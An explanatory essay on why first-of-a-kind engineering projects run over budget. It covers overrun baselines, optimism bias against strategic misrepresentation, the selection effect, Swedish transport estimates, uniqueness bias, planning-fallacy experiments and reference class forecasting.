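# Why first-of-a-kind projects overrun: cognitive, institutional and physical causes

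## Overruns, first-of-a-kind projects and three kinds of cause

A first-of-a-kind project is an engineering project whose main technology, scale or combination of parts has no commercial precedent. Later copies are called nth-of-a-kind. First-of-a-kind projects usually cost more, take longer and perform worse than planned. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, report that the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, cost 20 times the earliest estimate, and that the Concorde supersonic airliner cost 12 times the prediction.

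Researchers, auditors and builders disagree about why first-of-a-kind projects overrun. Some blame estimates they consider careless or dishonest. Others blame the way governments and lenders finance, license and contract for large works. Engineers often point to facts about materials, sites and scale that nobody could have known before building. The answer bears on the newer question of how much a superintelligent designer would reduce overruns. Here, a superintelligent designer means a hypothetical AI that reasons far better than any human team but obeys the same physical laws and starts with the same data.

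Energy investors use the term "first-of-a-kind" every day, but loosely. The US Department of Energy's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations (OCED, 2025) applies it to commercial-scale demonstration plants, which come between early technology development and commercial maturity. The office pays up to half the cost of such plants because, in its view, private investors will not take on the early risk fast enough or at sufficient scale. At an industry roundtable described in *The Case Against FOAK*, a post on the insurer New Energy Risk's blog, contractors, investors and insurers all defined the term differently. Their criteria included the bill of materials, the sponsor's balance sheet and the source of the feedstock. The post's own first criterion is new technology or a new integration of technology, which is close to the definition above.

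According to *From FOAK to NOAK*, an article in the trade newsletter CTVC, the risks that remain by the nth copy of a project are those common to all new projects, such as regulatory changes or a supplier's bankruptcy. A first project carries these risks as well as those that come from its novelty, so its overrun may have little to do with being first.

### Measuring overrun, delay and shortfall

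Cost overrun is actual cost minus estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate:

cost overrun = 100% × (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost

Both costs have to be in constant prices, so that general inflation does not count as overrun. The estimate in the formula is the baseline. The Sydney Opera House cost 15 times its estimate, an overrun of 1,400%. A RAND Corporation study of pioneer process plants instead used the cost growth ratio, which is estimated cost divided by actual cost, so a ratio of 0.5 means that a plant cost twice its estimate. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) note in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the comparison typically leaves out financing costs such as interest on loans. This omission is serious for late projects, because interest keeps accumulating while an unfinished plant earns nothing.

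Schedule slip is the delay between planned and actual completion, in months or as a percentage of the planned duration. Performance shortfall is the gap between a project's specified and actual performance. A plant designed for 1,000 tonnes a day that manages 600 has a shortfall of 40%. Writers on transport, including Flyvbjerg in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), measure a "benefit shortfall" instead. For a railway, that may mean fewer passengers than forecast, even if the trains work. A builder can stay within budget by accepting a lower output, so a small cost overrun alone is weak evidence that a project went well.

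The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. NASA reset its estimate for the James Webb Space Telescope several times, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked the changes. The telescope is a one-off scientific instrument, not a commercial plant, but several of its components were the first of their kind, including a cryocooler and a multi-layered sunshield the size of a tennis court. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021), published a few months before launch, gives an expected cost of about $9.7 billion and a launch date of October 2021. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) reports that the 2011 estimate of $8.8 billion was almost nine times the 1999 projection, which puts that projection at about $1 billion. An Associated Press story carried by Fox News in 2019 gives the same early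 figure and an original launch date of 2007.

| Baseline | Estimated cost | Overrun at the 2021 expected cost | Planned launch | Slip to October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First projection, 1999 | about $1 billion | about 870% | 2007 | about 14 years |
| Baseline of August 2009 | $4,963.6 million | 95% | June 2014 | 88 months |
| Replan of September 2011 | $8,835.0 million | 9% | October 2018 | 36 months |
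| Replan of June 2018 | $9,662.7 million | none | March 2021 | 7 months |

The money spent is the same in every row. The 95% is the ratio of two budget figures that were not converted to constant prices, so part of it may be inflation. The percentage also depends on which costs are counted. For the 2011 replan alone, GAO's *NASA* (2012) reports 140% growth in development cost, while a later GAO review reports 78% growth in life-cycle cost.

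The right baseline depends on the question, and researchers dispute the choice. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the formal decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved a project had sound figures. They accept that the budget at contract award is a better baseline for judging a contractor. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Cost Overruns in Large-scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, point out that the parties have sometimes committed themselves well before the formal vote, at what they call the "real decision to build". Estimates at that stage are usually lower, so an overrun measured from the formal decision can understate how much costs rose after the project had become hard to stop.

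### Cognitive, institutional and physical causes

A cognitive cause is a fault in the estimate or plan that better or more candid thinking with the same information would have avoided. The most common example is optimism bias, the unintended tendency to expect lower cost, shorter duration and fewer problems than experience warrants. An institutional cause lies in financing, regulation, contracts, supply chains, workforce or politics, such as a regulator that takes four years to decide on a licence or a supplier that can no longer make large forgings. A physical cause is a fact about materials, processes, sites or scale that nobody knew when the engineers fixed the design and that had to be learned by experiment or operation.

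Most of the literature on overruns uses an older division into technical, economic, psychological and political explanations. Flyvbjerg and colleagues described it in 2002, and Cantarelli and colleagues used it to sort a large body of work on transport projects. These four categories match the three kinds of cause only roughly.

| Older category | What the literature puts in it | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
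| Technical | Imperfect methods, thin data, honest mistakes, price rises, scope changes, poor planning and organisation | All three, depending on the item |
| Economic | Underestimates that pay, funding rules, weak contract management | Institutional, apart from the underestimate itself |
| Psychological | Optimism bias and other biases of judgement | Cognitive |
| Political | Forecasts manipulated in the pursuit of interests and power | On the border of cognitive and institutional |

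The word "technical" is the most likely to mislead, because it refers to the technique of forecasting and has little to do with welds or reactor physics. Cantarelli and colleagues use it to cover inappropriate organisational structure, which is institutional, and poor project design, which could have any kind of cause. They also concede that their economic and political categories barely differ, since both assume that people pursue their own advantage. *Survival of the Unfittest* merges the two into one "political-economic" explanation.

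Physical causes have no row of their own because the older division answers a narrower question, why estimates come out too low. In the 2002 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues grant that nobody can predict exactly which geological or safety problem will affect a given project, but maintain that planners can predict from past projects that some such problem will occur, and can budget for it. This argument is strong for a road or a conventional railway, where there are many past projects to consult, but weaker for the first plant of a new type, which may have no similar predecessors.

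Strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate understatement of cost or risk to win approval, is hard to classify. It is cognitive by the definition above, because the fault is in the estimate and a candid forecaster with the same information would have avoided it. Yet the forecaster may know the true cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite Don Pickrell's work on American cities that compete for transit grants from a limited federal budget, where a city that submits an honest figure risks losing the money to one that understates its costs. *Survival of the Unfittest* therefore traces the practice to organisational pressure and to agency problems, in which those who prepare a forecast have different interests from those who rely on it.

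Changing the grant rules would probably do more than replacing the forecaster, which would correct one estimate but leave the next forecaster under the same pressure. Although incentives drive strategic misrepresentation, it is still simplest to group it with the cognitive causes when sorting evidence, because honesty alone would have corrected the number. An outsider who has only the estimate cannot tell misrepresentation from optimism bias anyway, because a figure that is 40% too low looks the same whether or not its author believed it.

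### Root causes and overlapping shares

A proximate cause is the event immediately before the outcome, such as a late design change. A root cause is one whose removal would have prevented the outcome. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use this distinction in their 2018 paper, where they argue that human bias leads to an underestimate of the project's scope, which leads to scope changes during construction and then to overrun. They regard scope changes, complexity, geology and bad weather as causes but not root causes.

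A workable way to find the root cause of an overrun is to ask which change, made alone, would have prevented it. For example, the seals in a new plant might crack at operating temperature, so that the engineers have to redesign the cooling loop. The redesign is the proximate cause of the extra cost, but the plant would not run without it. Knowing how the seals behave before settling the design would have helped. The root cause is physical if only full-scale operation could have revealed the cracking, but institutional if a cheap bench test would have revealed it and the managers skipped the test to meet a funding deadline.

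An overrun can seldom be traced to just one kind of cause. For the Webb telescope, GAO listed optimistic cost and schedule estimates, analysis that did not reflect all the risks, and inadequate oversight of contractors. It also described faults that technicians found only when they assembled and tested the hardware, and said that projects that push the state of the art will always carry such risks. Some of the faults came from poor workmanship, and project officials acknowledged that some of the trouble since the start of integration and testing may have been avoidable. All three kinds of cause plausibly contributed, but GAO did not say how much of the $4.7 billion increase since 2009 was due to each.

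Even with complete data, such a split would be hard to make because the causes can multiply each other's effects. For example, a plant estimated at 100 might cost 240 because a redesign multiplied the work by 1.5, and slow licensing and site work multiplied the cost of all that work by 1.6 (100 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 240). The overrun is 140.

- Without the redesign the plant would have cost 160. That saves 80, or 57% of the overrun.
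- With the redesign but without the slow licensing and site work it would have cost 150. That saves 90, or 64% of the overrun.

The shares add up to 121% because they overlap. The redesign alone would have added 50, and the slow licensing and site work alone would have added 60. The other 30 of the overrun arose because the extra work from the redesign also had to go through the slow process. Removing either cause would have removed that 30, so both shares include it. Removing only one cause would not have prevented the whole overrun, and in such cases the test gives a fraction instead of a yes or no.

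An analyst can make the shares total 100% by adding the causes one at a time, but the shares then depend on the order. If the redesign is added first, it accounts for 50 of the 140 (36%) and the slow licensing and site work for 90 (64%). If it is added second, it accounts for 80 (57%) and the slow licensing and site work for 60 (43%). Averaging over the two orders gives the redesign 65, but removing the redesign would save 80 if nothing else changed.

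Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) models a case of disease as the result of several component causes acting together, each necessary to the mechanism. Removing any one of them prevents the case, so the whole case can be attributed to each. Percentages from studies of overruns need the same caution. If a study attributes 60% of an overrun to regulation, other causes may still account for more than 40%.

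### An accurate forecast and a cheaper project

A better forecast would also have removed the overrun in the example. Had the estimate been 240, the overrun would have been zero, even though the redesign and delays would still have happened and the owner would still have paid 240. By the test above, the bad estimate is therefore responsible for 100% of the overrun, on top of the 57% and 64% already assigned. This is how Flyvbjerg and colleagues can write that the problem is cost underestimation, not cost overrun, while engineers on the same project insist that it was the redesign. Forecasters are explaining why the estimate was wrong, while engineers are explaining why the plant cost so much. A cognitive cause can fully explain the error in the estimate but almost none of the plant's cost.

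Forecasting exactly 240 may also have been impossible. Suppose that slow licensing was predictable, and that half of all comparable plants need the redesign but nobody can say in advance which. Each plant then costs 160 or 240, and the best single estimate is the average, 200. If forecasters used 200 every time, half the plants would cost 20% more than forecast and half 20% less, with no overrun on average. For a plant that ended at 240, better thinking with the same information could have raised the forecast from 100 to 200. Forecasters could not have predicted the remaining 40 until they knew whether the plant needed the redesign.

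Estimating costs accurately can conflict with keeping them low. Some project promoters and forecasters have defended their own low estimates as a way to save public money, arguing that a generous budget encourages contractors to spend it. The economist Leonard Merewitz concluded in 1973 that "keeping costs low is more important than estimating costs correctly". Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject this argument because an underestimate inflates the ratio of benefits to costs, so a government may start a project that is not worth building, or pass over one that would have returned more. A plant that was worth building at 100 may not be worth building at 240, and a government needs to know that before it commits the money.

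## Large samples of infrastructure projects and the case for biased estimates

Most of the evidence that bad estimates cause overruns comes from roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Countries build so many of these that researchers can compare budgets with final costs in much larger samples than any first-of-a-kind technology allows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2002) compared the construction costs of 258 such projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Actual cost exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%.

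Railways had the largest average overrun, at 45%, followed by bridges and tunnels at 34% and roads at 20%. Individual projects varied so widely that these averages are poor forecasts for any single project. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points for the whole sample and 62 for bridges and tunnels.

Underestimates were more common and larger than overestimates, and chance alone would produce so lopsided a pattern in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Overruns showed no significant trend by year of decision, known for 111 projects, or by year of completion, known for 246. Underestimation was about as large as it had been 70 years earlier.

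### From lopsided errors to deception

Flyvbjerg and colleagues inferred the cause of these errors by elimination. If forecasters had made honest mistakes with thin data, they would have guessed too high about as often as too low, but they more often guessed too low. If poor methods had been the problem, estimates would have become more accurate as data and methods improved, but they had not. Optimism could explain the low estimates, but the researchers doubted that a whole profession could stay optimistic for 70 years without learning from its results. Forecasters had strong incentives to publish low figures and faced weak penalties for doing so. The researchers concluded that deliberate understatement fitted the data best.

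They also had some direct testimony. The planning scholar Martin Wachs had interviewed officials, consultants and planners who worked on American transit projects, and many told him they had to "cook" forecasts until the numbers satisfied their superiors. But Wachs had studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. The 2002 paper does not claim final proof that lying is the main cause, and it calls for interviews with forecasters on a large number of projects.

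The argument by elimination has gaps. Honest errors need not be symmetrical, because a project's cost can triple but can hardly fall by two thirds. A forecaster who quotes the most likely cost of such a project rather than the average cost will be too low on average without intending to deceive. But this cannot be the whole explanation. In a lognormal distribution, a standard model for quantities with a long upper tail, the actual cost exceeds the most likely cost 86% of the time only if the average cost is almost six times the most likely one, whereas the average overrun in the sample was 28%.

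The lack of a trend also has more than one possible explanation. If engineers took on harder projects as their estimating methods improved, the two changes could have cancelled out. A modest improvement could also go undetected among projects that differ so much from one another.

By 2018, Flyvbjerg and colleagues no longer argued against optimism as an explanation for overruns. They described delusion and deception as complementary explanations and treated human bias, both psychological and political, as the root cause. They had data on many more projects by then, but additional budgets and final costs do not help to distinguish delusion from deception.

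### Whether a missing allowance is always the root cause

The 2018 argument that bias matters more than geology and scope changes is strongest where planners knew such problems were common and still allowed too little for them, as with the Channel Tunnel between England and France. When its owner, Eurotunnel, sold shares to the public in 1987, the prospectus described the tunnelling techniques as well proven and 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the prospectus gave investors a best-case outcome and that earlier construction projects had repeatedly disproved its assumptions. The World Bank called this way of estimating the "EGAP principle", for "everything goes according to plan".

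But this argument applies to every overrun, because the estimate was by definition too low. "They should have allowed for it" is then as true of a plant whose new alloy cracked in a way nobody had seen before as it is of the Channel Tunnel. The claim is evidence of a cognitive cause only if the information available at the time justified a larger allowance, and it matters how much larger.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept a limit of this kind when they defend their own forecasts. Two of their critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, had cited the Edinburgh tram, which cost more than a forecast based on past projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that a budget with an 80% chance of being enough will still be exceeded one time in five, and that such an overrun does not discredit the method. They add that Edinburgh's planners later went back to conventional estimating. By the same reasoning, the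 root cause of an overrun can be bad luck, such as bad ground or a bankrupt supplier, with nobody's judgement at fault.

An analyst therefore has to divide an overrun, such as that of the plant that ended at 240 in the earlier example, into the part that better thinking would have covered and the part that nobody could have forecast. For roads and railways, which have a long record, most of the average overrun falls into the first, cognitive part. Critics who say afterwards that the planners of a first-of-a-kind plant should have allowed for a problem often rely on knowledge gained from the plant itself.

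### The dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui

In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the whole research programme, calling its findings "myths" and "fake news". Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied nearly as harshly. The substantive disagreements were about the baseline, the sample and the evidence of motive.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that measuring from the budget at the decision to build exaggerates overruns, and preferred the budget at contract award. But overruns are not rare even from the later baseline. In an earlier study, Love measured 58 Australian transport projects from contract award and found overruns in 55 of them (95%).

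They also objected that the 258 projects did not represent transport projects in general, and calculated that the sample should have contained 383. The original researchers had already said in 2002 that the sample was probably not representative, because they took every project for which they could find reliable data. They expect the true overruns to be larger, because organisations that keep good records probably manage well in other ways too, managers with embarrassing results have a reason to withhold them, and managers with several estimates to choose from may release the most flattering. This argument about the likely direction of the error is plausible, but it does not measure the error's size.

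In their reply on sample size, Flyvbjerg and colleagues are right that a highly significant result does not need a larger sample to rule out chance. But a significance test cannot show that projects with available records resemble those without. The later samples of 806 and 2,062 projects that they cite as confirmation include the original 258, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

A report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui quoted in their support, shows how much the choice of data matters. Its researchers collected data on 51 projects by hand and found that 65% had overrun, by 52% on average. In a consultancy's database of 542 projects, only 34% had overrun, and the average was 24%. The researchers had removed 56 projects from the database because their overruns exceeded the largest in the hand-collected set. They had also assumed no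 early overrun for the 68% of projects that lacked early figures.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui went too far when they wrote that no evidence at all supported the claims of delusion and deception. Besides the interviews by Wachs, Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a planner from their own 2004 study, who said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, since high costs reduce the chances of national funding. Such testimony establishes that some people understate costs on purpose, but not how many do or how much of the average overrun they account for.

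Project managers put less weight on deception. *Cost overruns in Swedish infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2023) describes a survey by Lind and Brunes of experienced managers at the Swedish Transport Administration and the country's largest contractors. About 65% thought that changes in scope and design and unexpected technical problems often caused overruns, compared with 44% for optimism in the early stages and 16% for deliberately low budgets. Managers have an interest in blaming events rather than judgement, and those who attribute overruns to bias regard scope changes and technical problems as only intermediate causes. But the survey suggests that people close to the work see many technical problems.

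Chapman and Quang (2021), in *Major Project Risk Management*, reviewed research published between 1960 and 2019 and found 51 papers that treated the "inside view", forecasting from the details of a project's own plan, as a root cause of project risk, and 28 that treated complexity as one. Few papers considered both. They quote Holweg and Maylor, who study complexity and consider it "fatalistic" to add money to a budget, because extra money does not prevent the problems.

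### Overruns without bias: the selection effect

Average overruns can also arise when every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose two projects would each cost 100. The estimators make random errors, so each project gets an estimate of 80 or 120 with equal chance, and the estimates are right on average. The government can afford one project and picks the one with the lower estimate.

| Estimate for project A | Estimate for project B | Estimate of the chosen project | Actual cost |
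|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 80 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| 120 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 100 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the chosen project's estimate averages 90, although nobody was biased. The chosen project goes over budget three times out of four, and the average overrun is about 15%. A project picked at random would overrun by about 4% on average, because an error of 20 is a larger share of 80 than of 120. With three candidates, the lowest estimate is 80 in seven cases out of eight, so the chosen project overruns 87.5% of the time, close to the 86% in the 2002 sample.

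Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that this selection effect is general. Let X be a project's actual payoff and Y its forecast payoff. If forecasts are unbiased, Y − X averages zero over all candidates. But if a higher Y makes a project even slightly more likely to go ahead, Y − X averages more than zero over the projects that do. Raising the required payoff widens this gap, because a project then needs a luckier forecast to pass. Choosing by forecast is still worthwhile, because the projects that go ahead are better on average than the full set of candidates.

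To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced an average cost overrun of about 15%, and errors of 50% produced an overrun of about 30%. When only a tenth of the candidates could be selected, errors of 40% produced an overrun of almost 40%. The average overruns in 21 studies they cite range from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could account for overruns of this size.

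The size of the errors was an assumption, since nobody has final costs for projects that were never built. The mechanism also works only if estimated cost influences which projects go ahead. Some studies in Sweden and Norway found that benefit-cost ratios had little or no influence on which projects were chosen, although Eliasson and Fosgerau think it safe to assume that cost nearly always matters when money is scarce. They accept that deception occurs but object to inferring it from lopsided errors, and they say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument without refuting his conclusion.

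Selection also helps to explain why estimators seemed not to learn. If their errors balance out across all candidate projects, they have no bias to correct, and they never find out that some of the rejected projects would have come in under their estimates. Selection would still cause smaller overruns if estimates became more precise, so 70 years of steady overruns suggest that precision did not improve or that competition for funding became fiercer.

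If anyone is making a mistake, it is the body that chooses between the projects. A government that understood this selection effect could budget 100 whichever project had the lower estimate, which would remove the average overrun without making either project cheaper. The effect should be stronger for first-of-a-kind projects, because their estimates vary more. A funder who picks the new reactor or fuel-plant design with the lowest estimate will tend to pick the one whose cost has, by chance, been underestimated the most.

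### Swedish estimates from first plan to final cost

Sweden's records can show when an estimate went wrong, unlike samples that compare one budget with one final cost, because the government lists its transport investments in a twelve-year plan and revises it every four years. A project enters the plan at an early planning stage, then moves to late planning and to "ready for construction", and the government has to approve each step. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed every project through successive plans and separately compared estimates with final costs for the 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022. Eliasson's 2023 paper summarises a similar, earlier comparison of 86 projects by Sweden's National Audit Office.

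| Source | Estimates compared | Average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliasson | First entry in the plan to ready for construction | almost 60% | about 20% |
| Eliasson | Last plan before the go-ahead to final cost | 11% | 4% |
| Eliasson | Go-ahead decision to final cost | 4% | 1% |
| National Audit Office | 2004 plan to 2018 plan | 165% | 60% |
| National Audit Office | Start of construction to final cost | 2% | −3% |

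Nearly all of the increase came before construction began. Once engineers had settled the design and examined the ground, their estimates were close to the final cost on average, with a standard deviation of 22% across projects. Eliasson adjusted the early figures with a construction cost index that has risen faster than general inflation for decades, so they understate the increase in real terms. The Audit Office had complained about this practice before. For railways finished between 2005 and 2009, the rail authority reported an average overrun of 25%, but the auditors found 55% when they started from the first estimate and corrected only for general inflation.

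About 70% of projects became more expensive between first entry and readiness for construction, but half rose by 20% or less, and a minority with very large increases pulled the average up to almost 60%. The most common change was close to zero. Early estimates would produce this pattern if they gave the most likely cost of a project and left out the small chance of a very expensive outcome.

Eliasson, who works at the Swedish Transport Administration and Linköping University, thinks the agency's estimators have little reason to cheat, because its budget depends on the total national grant, not on the estimates for individual projects. Outside promoters do have a reason, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed its costs in detail. Early estimates are also uncertain because the design is still open and nobody has surveyed the soil, and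 no method of calculation can remove that uncertainty.

In his view the root cause is institutional. The government has chances during planning to drop projects that have become too expensive, but it removes fewer than a handful at each revision, and often none. Projects are therefore in effect chosen on their earliest and least reliable estimates. This is the early "real decision to build" that Cantarelli and colleagues described. Because cancellation is unlikely, managers have less reason to look for savings, and landowners and municipalities whose consent is needed can demand expensive additions.

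The Swedish figures also explain part of the disagreement over bias. Researchers will find large, lopsided errors if they measure from the first plan, but almost none if they measure from the go-ahead. The accuracy of the late estimates counts against the idea that forecasters are incurably biased, because the same profession produced both sets. But it doesn't show why the early estimates were low. Forecasters may have lacked information or candour, or the projects that looked cheapest may have been the ones that got into the plan. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Eliasson cites a study of Italian projects that found large overruns during construction, where the contracting authorities had tended to overestimate what they needed.

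The comparison with Sweden applies only partly to a first-of-a-kind plant. Surveys and detailed design give railway engineers most of the information they need before construction starts, but the builders of a new type of plant may discover the problems that add most to its cost only after approval, when they run it.

### Uniqueness bias and projects that really are new

Planners often say that their project has no useful precedents. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, treat this as a distinct cognitive bias, the tendency to see one's project as more unusual than it is. They describe a project manager at a logistics company who rated the installation of a standard warehouse software package as absolutely unique because it was the first in the Czech Republic, although the company was already running the same package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

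To test whether seeing a project as unique is associated with worse results, the researchers obtained budgets and final costs for information technology projects from 34 organisations and interviewed the leaders of 219 of the projects. Each leader rated, on a scale from one to ten, how unique the project was and therefore how hard to compare with others. Across the 167 projects with usable cost data, each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher, a difference of 45 points between the two ends of the scale. The estimated risk of an extreme overrun, 76% or more, rose from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 37% at the top. Perceived uniqueness had no significant relationship with delays or shortfalls in benefits, but the data on these were more limited.

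The researchers then checked whether the projects were as unusual as their leaders believed. For all 59 projects that scored seven or more, they found similar work, done earlier or at the same time, in the same organisation or industry. Of the 23 that scored nine or ten, 18 replaced old computer systems. They concluded that perceived uniqueness has little to do with actual uniqueness and harms a project by discouraging its managers from learning from others.

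The direction of cause is uncertain because the leaders gave their ratings after the projects finished. Someone whose budget has doubled may well remember the project as exceptional. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics cannot rule this out, though they think it less likely than the reverse. The ratings may also have tracked real difficulty. Leaders gave higher scores to projects with complex processing, shifting requirements and many unknowns in the design, and a short description of scope would hide most of these differences. For example, two projects to replace old banking systems could have the same short description even if only one had to preserve 30 years of undocumented code.

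Since every supposedly unique project turned out to have precedents, the sample contained no true first-of-a-kind project and cannot show how much real novelty adds to cost. The paper casts doubt on whether many truly unique projects exist. It quotes the NASA leadership during the Apollo programme, which insisted that the basic knowledge and technology for a Moon landing already existed. That was a good reason to study earlier spaceflights, but it did not show how much the remaining work would cost.

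The most useful example comes from Sweden, where an official had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations and storing the waste when hardly any country had carried out a planned decommissioning. Consultants had given him a lower risk of overrun than the one for ordinary roads and railways, which made no sense to him. He decided to take the transport figure as a minimum, collect money from the nuclear industry on that basis and revise the amount as experience accumulated. The transport data showed that the consultants' figure was too low, though they could not give him the right allowance.

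First-of-a-kind projects can use the same method. Their planners may lack close precedents for the new part, but they have plenty for the concrete, contracts and permits. If they ignore these precedents, the resulting overrun has a cognitive cause even though the plant is new. How far the allowance should exceed the minimum depends on facts about the new part that the precedents do not contain.

### Little new technology in the samples

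Most of the transport projects in Flyvbjerg's samples used established technology. In the 2002 data, high-speed railways had larger overruns than urban ones, which had larger overruns than conventional lines, and tunnels overran more than bridges. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that complex technology and geology might have an effect, but the groups were too small for the differences to be statistically significant.

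They also offer a competing explanation for the gap between roads and the other types. Most American highway money goes to the states by formula, so a road agency with a fixed budget gains little from a low estimate. Promoters of railways, bridges and tunnels more often have to win a vote. Records that give only a project's type, location, date, budget and final cost are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. That would require a measure of how new the technology was, which some studies of process plants include.

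Other omissions matter more for new technology than for old. The 2002 study measures actual cost at completion, so it excludes projects that owners abandoned halfway because the process would not work. It also counts only construction costs, so it would miss performance shortfalls, which are a much greater danger for a new chemical plant than for a road.

The samples are still a useful benchmark. If projects with established technology overrun by 28% on average, a 30% overrun on the first plant of a new type is no evidence that novelty contributed. An overrun of 150% needs more explanation, but subtracting 28 points from it does not give the share due to physical causes. Novelty can raise the overrun even where the materials and processes behave exactly as the engineers expected, because designers have fewer past results to check their optimism against and because estimates vary more, which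 makes the selection effect larger.

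## Experiments on estimators and trials of corrected forecasts

Project records can't separate optimism from deception, but psychologists can come closer by asking for forecasts that people have no reason to falsify.

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of forecasting a task. People who take the inside view work from the details of the task and imagine the steps to completion, while people who take the outside view ask how similar tasks turned out. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people rely too much on the inside view. They used the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late.

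### The planning fallacy experiments

The best-known tests are in Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They first asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average, but those who finished took 55.5. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, the students predicted 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half met even that prediction. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (a correlation of 0.77).

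In a second study, students named tasks that they intended to finish within a week. They expected academic work to take 5.8 days, and it took 10.7. Other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 days instead of the expected 5.0. The researchers told some students beforehand that they would check the predictions, but those students were just as optimistic as the rest. The students were 74% certain on average that they would finish the academic work on time, and 37% did. People can therefore underestimate even when they believe their own figures and aren't competing for funding. This doesn't rule out deception in transport planning, where the incentives are much stronger.

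A third group of students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans and likely progress, 3% about possible obstacles and 7% about past experience.

The fourth study tested whether the outside view would improve predictions. The researchers gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group only predicted when they would finish. The second group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work before predicting. The third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described how that might happen, before predicting. The computer recorded when they actually finished.

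| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled past work and linked it to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling past experience made almost no difference to predictions. Linking that experience to the current task removed the bias because predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early, but the typical error was as large as before. Buehler and colleagues point out that students would have been far too pessimistic if their predictions had exactly copied their usual pattern. In a fifth study, observers who predicted other people's completion times made more use of past experience and overestimated those times.

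Student assignments are very different from power stations, but Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long overhauls of generating equipment would take. Experience of one's own routine work seems to reduce this bias. In *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021) asked nine surgeons to forecast how long 759 operations would take. The surgeons underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3% but showed no such bias about the time they would spend operating.

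Large projects also use teams of estimators. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) found that people who had discussed a task in a group made more optimistic estimates, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine. Notes that the participants made afterwards suggested that those in groups had thought more positively, dwelling on their skill at the task and their team-mates' apparent ability. This is the only experiment on the question covered here, and it counts against the view of some critics of the bias explanation that a team corrects its members' optimism.

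Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's 2012 review, *From Origami to Software Development*, found more reports of underestimation than of overestimation, but the balance depended on the type of study. Attempts to replicate some remedies have failed. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students became more realistic after listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not reproduce the result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018).

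*Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* offers a rival explanation, that people may consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Correcting these memories is one of the few interventions that have improved accuracy as well as reducing bias. If this explanation is right, estimators need written records of past projects more than advice to think about those projects.

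### How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting uses such records instead of memory. The forecaster collects the estimates and final costs of completed projects similar to the planned one, then ranks their overruns from smallest to largest. The funder decides how much risk of an overrun to accept, and the forecaster finds the percentage increase in the estimate, called an uplift, that would have covered the corresponding share of past projects. The International Transport Forum (2015) says the purpose is to compare projects more fairly.

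*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, reports Flyvbjerg's uplifts for railways. Adding 40% to an estimate gives an even chance that the budget will be enough, and adding 68% cuts the risk of an overrun to 10%. A railway estimated at £500 million would get a budget of £700 million or £840 million. The calculation doesn't show whether the extra money will go on tunnels, signals or land.

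The British Treasury's guidance lets planners argue for a smaller uplift if they manage risk well. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues object that nobody has shown how many risks a team must deal with, or how thoroughly, to justify a given reduction. Planners can therefore fall back on the inside view when they decide how much to reduce the uplift.

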